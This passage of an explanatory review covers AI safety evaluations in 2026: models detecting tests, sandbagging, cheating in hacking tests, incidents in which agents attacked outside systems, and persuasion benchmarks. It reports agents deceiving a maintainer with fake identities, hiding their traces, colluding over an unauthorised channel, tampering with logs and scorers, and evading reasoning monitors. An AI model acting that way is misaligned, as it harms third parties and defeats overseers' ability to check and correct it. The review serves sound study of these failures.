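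The other method was to show a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which was more likely to be the test. Guessing would be right half the time. The real transcripts came from AISI staff's own work with Claude Code. When the simulation used the same everyday tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time and most did worse than chance, so AISI's imitation of Claude Code was fairly convincing. The sabotage scenarios were less convincing, and in April 2026 AISI found that all four newer models could reliably tell them from real use when asked.

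Models often suspected they were being tested because the tasks were sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion may do limited harm, because a model that met the same tasks in real use would be just as suspicious, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour. This is reasonable, but AISI's data can't confirm it, because the comparison transcripts came from work inside AISI and not from safety research at an AI company. A proper check would need records that only the developers have.

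Recognising a test invalidates the result only if the model then acts differently. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then give the answers their evaluators expect. Besides using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

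Evaluators can partly correct for this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. If a model did so in 36.3% of 300 clean runs, 191 runs would remain and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. The remaining runs could still include some in which the model suspected a test but didn't say so.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets despite being told in its prompt that it was in a hacking evaluation. It may have treated those targets as part of the exercise, in which case the simulation could overstate how likely it is to launch such attacks elsewhere.

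### Underperforming on purpose

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform on tests ("sandbag") when told to, but it had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

That was less reassuring than it sounds, because sandbagging is hard to detect. In the same month, AISI published the results of an auditing game in which auditors tried ten detection methods on a set of models, some of which were designed to underperform. The auditors could not reliably tell those models from the others.

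In November 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. This is closer to the behaviour AISI tests for in its sabotage scenarios than to hiding an ability in a capability test. AISI had not found that behaviour in the models it tested.

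How worrying this is depends on why Astra did it. One innocent explanation is that safety training had made Astra avoid writing attacks, even for researchers with a good reason to want them. The behaviour would then resemble the Claude models' refusals, except that Astra didn't openly refuse. Whatever the reason, testers can no longer assume that a model does its best unless told not to.

### Cheating

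Cheating distorts test scores in the other direction, making a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. In AISI's hacking tests, a model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers in a simulated environment. It may attack the assigned target, but it may not search the internet for the solution or attack the computer that runs the test.

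All five models in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder reported rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With about 475 runs per model, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. All the rates are lower bounds, since the AI monitor that AISI used to find cheating may have missed some.

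More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, which suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour. A more capable model may still do more damage when it cheats. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but failed and did no damage.

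Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check, because the models did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. Reading a model's reasoning helps only sometimes. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, but often the reasoning didn't mention the cheating at all.

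AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result. As far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated their published scores, but they can't be certain. The review takes time that testers often lack shortly before a release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether clean results are reassuring

The best evidence that a clean audit result is informative comes from a test of the auditors. Anthropic had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models, three of them overt saboteurs and two benign. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. Five models is limited evidence, although random guessing would classify all five correctly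 only one time in 32. The larger limitation is that the test covered only overt sabotage, so it provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that misbehaves rarely, or only in circumstances the auditors don't think to create.

The best evidence that audits can miss severe misalignment also comes from Anthropic. After Claude Mythos 5 acted on outside systems during a hacking test in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

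When AISI later simulated hacking tests of this kind, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in more than a quarter of the runs, even though models can often recognise tests. This could mean that scenario testing works but needs more scenarios, and that the auditors had covered the wrong situations. But AISI designed its simulations after real incidents had shown it which situations to test. Testers can't count on having such incidents to guide them before the next unfamiliar situation, and a first failure there may be serious.

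The sceptics are right about unfamiliar settings, but clean results still have some value. If a model sabotaged a tenth of its safety research assignments, whether or not it suspected a test, 300 runs would almost certainly reveal it. A clean result is good evidence against frequent misconduct of this kind, but weak evidence against misconduct that is rare or happens only when the model believes the situation is real.

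Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, treats a clean result as one part of a larger case. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), its staff list four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
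2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning about it.

A scenario test can support only the second claim. The fourth is already in some doubt. OpenAI found that, under adversarial conditions, models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers had instructed them to. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions overall, but it took the evasion as a reason to develop audits that don't depend on a model's written reasoning.

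Outside testers can't check the other claims if they see only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need the same access as employees, partly because serious risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become such an evaluator. Its point about timing is still sound, because testing a finished model can't prevent something the model did during development.

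AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) raises a similar concern. It warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described it as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. AISI wants to work with developers on the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. It is not seeking to make these practices and controls compulsory, though they could later inform formal standards.

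## Incidents in 2026 in which agents under test acted on outside systems

In the summer of 2026, agents in several hacking tests went beyond their assigned targets and acted on other people's systems. Nobody had designed these tests to find out whether the agents would do that, so accounts of the events are most like medical case reports, which describe what happened to one patient, often because nobody has seen it before.

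### The AISI incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network. Seven models made 122 attempts. AISI's staff had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common in tests meant to find the most a model can do.

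On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

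The AI Security Institute then reviewed all 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing malicious code, and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also tried to get other people, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

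The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and only because people were vigilant, as no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

The agent needed a person's approval to add code to the project, and it tried to get that approval by deception. Its instructions contained nothing about deceiving anyone. The AI Security Institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

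This was manipulation by almost any definition, since a maintainer can't properly assess a proposal when its supporters are all the same agent. Although it failed, it was also process harm in Google DeepMind's sense, meaning an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning. The incident is weak evidence of how well such manipulation works, because a busier maintainer might not have resisted it as this careful one did.

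In experiments on persuasion, researchers usually tell a model to persuade someone and measure whether it succeeds. In this case the model tried to persuade someone without being told to, as one step in a technical task unrelated to persuasion. A tester who looked for manipulation only in conversations with users would have missed it, because the target was a third party who had never agreed to talk to the agent.

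### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI couldn't say how far the model believed they were. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

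Agents on long tasks periodically replace their record of earlier work with a summary, because a model can only read so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They had the model continue the task from the edited summary in some runs, and in others asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

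With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the information about harm made no visible difference to what it did. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

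Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but projects run by people often have one too. Another was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of it. This is circular, because it takes for granted that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Every invalid argument favoured continuing, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

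The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task. They describe their evidence for that cause as indirect, because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour. The gap between the models' answers and their actions is firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on interpreting that reasoning correctly.

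Mythos 5 could often say correctly whether an action would be acceptable and then do the wrong thing. This shows a weakness in a popular, inexpensive safety check, which is to ask a model that question. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident found that the company's automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 either, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

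### The pause and the new safeguards

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work.

- Internet access: AISI added finer network controls to its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default.
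- Monitoring: new systems watch a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, general security monitoring had noticed the activity only after the fact.
- Test design: testers now assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task can be solved by the intended route.

These changes are sensible because none of them depends on the model behaving well. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published as guidance in November, takes the same approach. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke.

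An agent tested with restricted internet access may perform worse than the same model would if a real attacker used it, so the results may understate the danger. Better containment should also mean fewer real incidents to learn from. Testers will then depend more on simulations, which models can sometimes recognise.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Earlier that July, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. The investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

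OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, where they were supposed to work alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test, ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

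According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. This fits the order of events, because the agents already had a universal cheat and so had little need for the answers, but they did need to know whether the scorer would catch them. It also makes the incident more worrying, because a developer can deal with stolen answers by storing them more securely, but these agents were trying to defeat people's checks on their work.

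According to noze, the investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Researchers rely on transcripts to detect cheating, sabotage and awareness of being tested, so spoofing is a problem for much of the field's evidence, including other case reports.

The quality of a case report also depends on what the company lets people see. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which METR's report did quote. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

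### What the cases can't show

Case reports are most useful for showing the order in which events happened. No planned test had indicated that an agent would invent supporters for its own code, hide what it had done when challenged, and leave behind accounts that other agents could use.

These incidents are much weaker evidence of how often agents act this way. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35%, but later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left for them. The problem is worse in the OpenAI case, where 700 of 1,200 agents joined an attack they were discussing with one another, so it is impossible to tell how many would have attacked alone.

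The cases also don't establish which models are prone to this. At AISI, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about nine runs each, 44 in total. A model that took no unsanctioned actions in nine runs could still take them in 28% of runs. The reported cases are also a biased sample, because people only report the incidents they notice. AISI noticed its incident because an agent happened to use a suspicious route out of the network, and the institute has since been auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

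Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to compare how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
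| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 has a better record, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

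These rates don't measure how models behave in ordinary use. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which recreates the pressure of the original incident. That probably explains some of the difference between Mythos 5's 60% here and its 21% in July.

### Loss of control or careless testing

Some people see these incidents as an early form of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Others blame careless test design, and there is a lot of evidence for this view. AISI gave its agents internet access, switched off the filters and, according to Out-Law, had not "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its scope.

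Anthropic found an even clearer design failure in four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model in that position has some excuse for treating the systems it finds as part of the exercise.

The "DO NOT ATTACK" result also supports this view, since a clear prohibition reduced continued attacks from all 25 runs to 3 of 25. AISI had left out such instructions because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed them. With only 25 runs, however, the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%, which is too high for an agent that can reach outside systems.

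Out-Law also reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. That is unlikely to explain AISI's report, which mostly describes the institute's own mistakes.

But poor design doesn't explain everything the agents did. In some of AISI's runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. No agent was told to invent identities or to disguise its earlier activity when challenged. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged its own model's behaviour severe. Järviniemi and colleagues point to further incidents involving models from Meta and Google, so the problem isn't confined to one developer's training or one institute's tests.

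"Loss of control" is too strong a description of what happened at AISI. The agents were apparently trying to finish their assigned task and showed no sign of having a goal of their own. They did not try to break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's systems, and staff shut them down without difficulty after noticing the activity. The OpenAI case comes closer to loss of control, because hundreds of agents coordinated for days through an unapproved channel and worked against the system that was checking them.

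Test design explains how the agents could reach real people, and the models' training probably explains why they deceived them. AISI's new controls address only the agents' access to people, and only inside AISI. In August the institute had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But as AISI (2026) points out, people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, and an agent doing ordinary work often needs the internet access that AISI can now withhold.

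## Tests of manipulative behaviour with simulated users

AISI's hacking test, in which an agent tried to deceive a maintainer, was not designed to detect deception. Other tests check for manipulation directly. In most of them, the model talks to a simulated user instead of a person, so a developer or government can run them on every new model.

### One automated conversation

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, describe a typical design. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which someone wants advice or comfort. In one of their examples, a person about to retire has to decide where to put a pension. This person can't accept any loss, knows little about finance and has found sources that disagree about the risks. The test then runs as follows:

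1. The tested model, which plays an assistant, receives an instruction that states its main objective. The simulated user can't see this instruction.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays the user. It receives a profile with the person's habits and weak points, and opens with the question about the pension.
3. The two models talk for four turns. Each time, the tested model writes out its reasoning and then a reply, but the user sees only the reply. The user asks follow-up questions, raises doubts or reacts emotionally, as the profile suggests.
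4. GPT-4o also acts as the judge. It reads both the replies and the reasoning, and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 techniques, including invented facts, false urgency and emotional blackmail. The sum is the model's manipulation score.
5. A separate score from 0 to 1 records how far the simulated user kept an independent judgement.

The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used at Google DeepMind instead checks each reply for eight manipulative cues, such as false promises and appeals to guilt or fear. The result is the share of replies with at least one cue, which is easier to interpret than a sum of 15 scores.

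Yue and colleagues tested 13 models. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as those four but scored lower, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative. In 13,000 conversations, the judge found no case of a model flatly denying a fact.

The total can be misleading, however. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for obfuscation and "strategic sandbagging" went up. They suspect that the model was only wording its answers more cautiously, in which case the judge was counting caution as manipulation.

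### Helping someone manipulate and manipulating unasked

A refusal benchmark shows whether a model will help someone manipulate others, for example by writing a letter that frightens an elderly man into changing his will. A propensity test shows whether the model manipulates people without being asked, which is a separate risk because it doesn't require a malicious user.

Akbulut and colleagues compared the two situations using Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with real people about public policy. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side, and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. The lower figure may matter more in practice, because a company that wants its chatbot to sell something will give it a goal but probably won't tell it to make customers feel guilty.

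The same contrast appears in tests of whether models pretend to be human. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found that all eight flagship models tested hid that they were AI when the operator told them to. When the task rewarded it, seven also claimed to be human without being told to.

### The Attempt to Persuade benchmark

The clearest published design is in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers tell the tested model to convince a user of a statement over three rounds of conversation. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. After each message from the tested model, an AI judge decides whether it tried to persuade the user, and another model checks whether it refused.

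The benchmark has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping for ransom. The score does not depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind. Kowal and colleagues argue that an attempt to persuade that fails with one listener may succeed with another, and that for the worst crimes even a very low success rate would be serious.

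Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o tried to argue for the harmful ones on 59 of the 100 topics, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on around 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused on subjects such as violence and human trafficking.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 harmful acts, and it refused every time, although it had often tried to persuade users to commit them. GPT-4o would have received a perfect score on a refusal benchmark that covered only requests for practical help.

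Kowal and colleagues explicitly instruct the model to persuade, although they call what they measure a propensity. The benchmark therefore shows how a model would respond to a propagandist, but provides little evidence about whether it would try to persuade users without being told to.

### Whether models admit to being AI

*RealityTest* (2026), which AISI published in June, tests a simpler behaviour. It measures whether a model admits to being an AI when someone asks.

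AISI's researchers first surveyed a representative sample of 503 people in the UK to find out when people are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Of those surveyed, 62.6% had been unsure at some point, mostly in customer service. Because scams and fake dating profiles rarely came up in the survey, the researchers also read 50 Reddit discussions about them.

They then showed scenarios of these kinds to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether the speaker was human. Participants typed or recorded their answers in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. Only 31% of the 3,152 answers were direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" In other answers, participants asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call or tried to trick an AI into giving a recipe. People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, perhaps because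 the question could offend a real match. An AI model also generated questions for comparison, and these varied much less than the human ones, even among direct questions.

In the test, the model receives a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about whether to reveal that it is an AI. It then gets one of the real questions. The published results use only the direct questions, for which an honest answer is easiest to define.

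Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. GPT-5.1's rate was 86% and GPT-4o's was 13%, while all of Google's models were near the bottom. Evasive answers also count as failures to disclose, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model usually lied.

The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, at 26% versus 18% in text and 37% versus 10% in speech. A tester who used only a few standard phrasings could therefore get a misleading score for almost any model.

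The researchers also tested the three best text models and the three best speech models under pressure. These models disclosed that they were AI 75–91% of the time on average when they had no role, and 52–78% of the time when they had one. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" lowered the rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% without a role to less than 5%.

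This drop shows obedience to the operator more than a tendency to lie. A good score still offers little protection against fraud, because a scammer can add the same sentence. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more or much less often, depending on the subject.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory includes persuasion in its reports on the risks of frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is especially useful because the laboratory ran almost the same test on people and on a simulated user.

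In both versions, a "voter" rates a proposal, such as a ban on disposable plastics, from 1 to 10. The tested model then tries to move the voter towards the opposite view over several turns, and the voter gives a new rating. Any movement in the intended direction counts as a success. The human version had 8,913 participants. In the simulated version, OpenAI's o4-mini played every voter, with starting opinions distributed like those of the human participants.

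In another test, simulated voters cast yes-or-no votes on public policy. Success rates ranged from 57% to 97% across more than 20 models and settings. The laboratory placed most models in its "yellow zone" for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulated tests on ten newer models in an updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The models moved the simulated voter's rating in 82.2–98.8% of conversations and won the vote in 65.3–94.4%. The report concludes that persuasive ability has grown considerably, but the new experiments involved no people, so they show only that newer models are better at persuading another model.

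How a model ranks against others can depend on the task. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten models at changing ratings and the highest at winning votes. A government deciding which models needed closer attention would have reached opposite conclusions about this one depending on which test it used.

### How well AI judges agree with people

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck:

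κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the Attempt to Persuade benchmark, the AI judge matched the majority view of three researchers on 84% of messages. Its kappa was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, since (0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.66. The judge in *RealityTest* had a higher kappa of 0.895, probably because it is easier to tell whether a model has admitted to being an AI than whether it is trying to persuade.

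The three researchers didn't always agree with one another either, scoring 0.57 on a similar measure for more than two people. On the plainly harmful topics, their agreement rose to 0.76, while the judge's kappa with their majority view fell to 0.55, so the judge was less reliable than people on the topics that matter most. The judge's task was harder than usual because the researchers had left obvious refusals out of the sample and deliberately included rare cases.

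The choice of AI judge had a moderate effect on the results. Five judges read the same conversations on harmful topics and found that GPT-4o had attempted persuasion in 56–65% of them, depending on the judge. These estimates are precise enough to show that GPT-4o often attempts persuasion on such topics, but not to rank two models whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

AI judges are much worse at grading how strong an attempt is. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a random level of intensity and had the judge guess the level. With 100 levels, the judge was right 2% of the time and kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85. The persuading models may be partly responsible, since they perhaps can't make level 40 different from level 45. Even so, the result is a reason to trust yes-or-no labels more than the graded scores that Yue and colleagues add up.

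A judge that works well on one subject may fail on another. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against 5,401 human annotations. These all came from conversations about public policy, so they didn't use the judge on their conversations about health and finance.

### Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

The Shanghai laboratory's paired tests provide the most direct comparison. These are the success rates of the nine models that took part in both.

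| Persuading model | With people | With the simulated voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The simulated voter was easier to persuade than real people. On average, the models succeeded 76% of the time with the simulated voter and 51% with people. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that models can't directly stand in for people, but it sees a similar trend in both sets of results and hopes researchers can correct for the difference.

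The trend is weaker than that suggests. GPT-4o was second best at persuading the simulated voter but second worst at persuading people. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance with only nine models. Subtracting a constant from the simulated results would correct for a voter that was uniformly more gullible than people, but it would not correct GPT-4o's ranking.

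*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. Six models imitated 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and took neutral positions too often. They also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Simulated users can therefore be too easy or too hard to persuade, depending on the set-up.

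Models and people also respond to different features of an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' reactions to single arguments with people's and found little agreement (kappas of 0.08 to 0.18). People gave more weight to new content and assertive language, while the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

A simulated user's resistance to persuasion depends partly on its training. To protect AI agents from manipulation, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on records of how people resist persuasion. The average change in the models' ratings fell by 62% and 49%. The choice of simulated user therefore largely determines how persuasive the tested model appears.

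Simulated users may be able to imitate people more closely. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) describes a simulated user that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability after each message. It scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary simulated users. This is promising, but researchers still have to show that such a user would rank persuaders as people do.

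When testers count attempts at manipulation, it doesn't matter whether the simulated user gives in, but the user can still affect the results because the tested model reacts to what the user writes. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in those with real people. In the Attempt to Persuade benchmark, GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts on harmful topics rose from 64% to 71% when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user instead of GPT-4o.

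### Why a model can use many techniques and move nobody

A judge can recognise a technique in the text, but whether it works depends on the reader. Someone who notices an attempt to make them feel guilty may trust the model less and hold their view more firmly. In DeepMind's conversations with real people, appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with people changing their minds less. This doesn't show that the appeals backfired, because the model may have turned to guilt when a person was already resisting. Either way, a high count of such appeals would be poor evidence that the model was succeeding.

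Simulated users gave the opposite result. Yue and colleagues found that emotional blackmail was the technique most closely associated with a loss of independent judgement, and that the total manipulation score correlated at −0.89 with the user's resistance. Since GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, that figure may reflect how GPT-4o models manipulation more than how manipulation affects people.

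Counting cues can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to miss manipulation. A model that mentions only the true facts that favour one side might use none of DeepMind's eight cues and still be very persuasive. Both mistakes may help explain why cue counts didn't reliably predict success in DeepMind's experiments.

### The case for using them anyway

Some tests can only use simulated users, because no ethics board would let researchers try to recruit volunteers to a terrorist group or wear down someone who is lonely and depressed.

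The Attempt to Persuade benchmark also takes only about ten minutes to run on a model that a developer offers online, so a tester can repeat it after every update. This has already been useful. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that they told Google about their findings, and that willingness to persuade on extreme topics was more than 50 percentage points lower in a later version of Gemini 2.5. That change is much larger than the disagreement between judges, and detecting it did not require measuring how many people the earlier version would have convinced.

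The tests are much less reliable as estimates of harm. The Shanghai laboratory's 98.8% success rate does not predict how many voters a model could sway, and a low manipulation score doesn't show that a model has little influence. Evaluators could reasonably run the cheap tests on every model, treat large changes in the results as warnings, and spend the money for human trials on the models that produce those warnings. Some models should also be tested in human trials without a warning, because the cheap tests can miss persuasion that uses no recognisable trick.

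Testers can also collect material from people once and reuse it. *RealityTest* took its questions from 784 people, and AISI has published the written ones, so anyone can put them to a new model without recruiting participants.

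## Experiments on whether chatbots change people's beliefs

Researchers also experiment on people, because a simulated user can't show whether a chatbot changes what real people think. AISI's staff have led two large series of these experiments. In one, they looked for the features that make a model persuasive, and in the other, they compared models with expert human persuaders.

### How a belief-change experiment works

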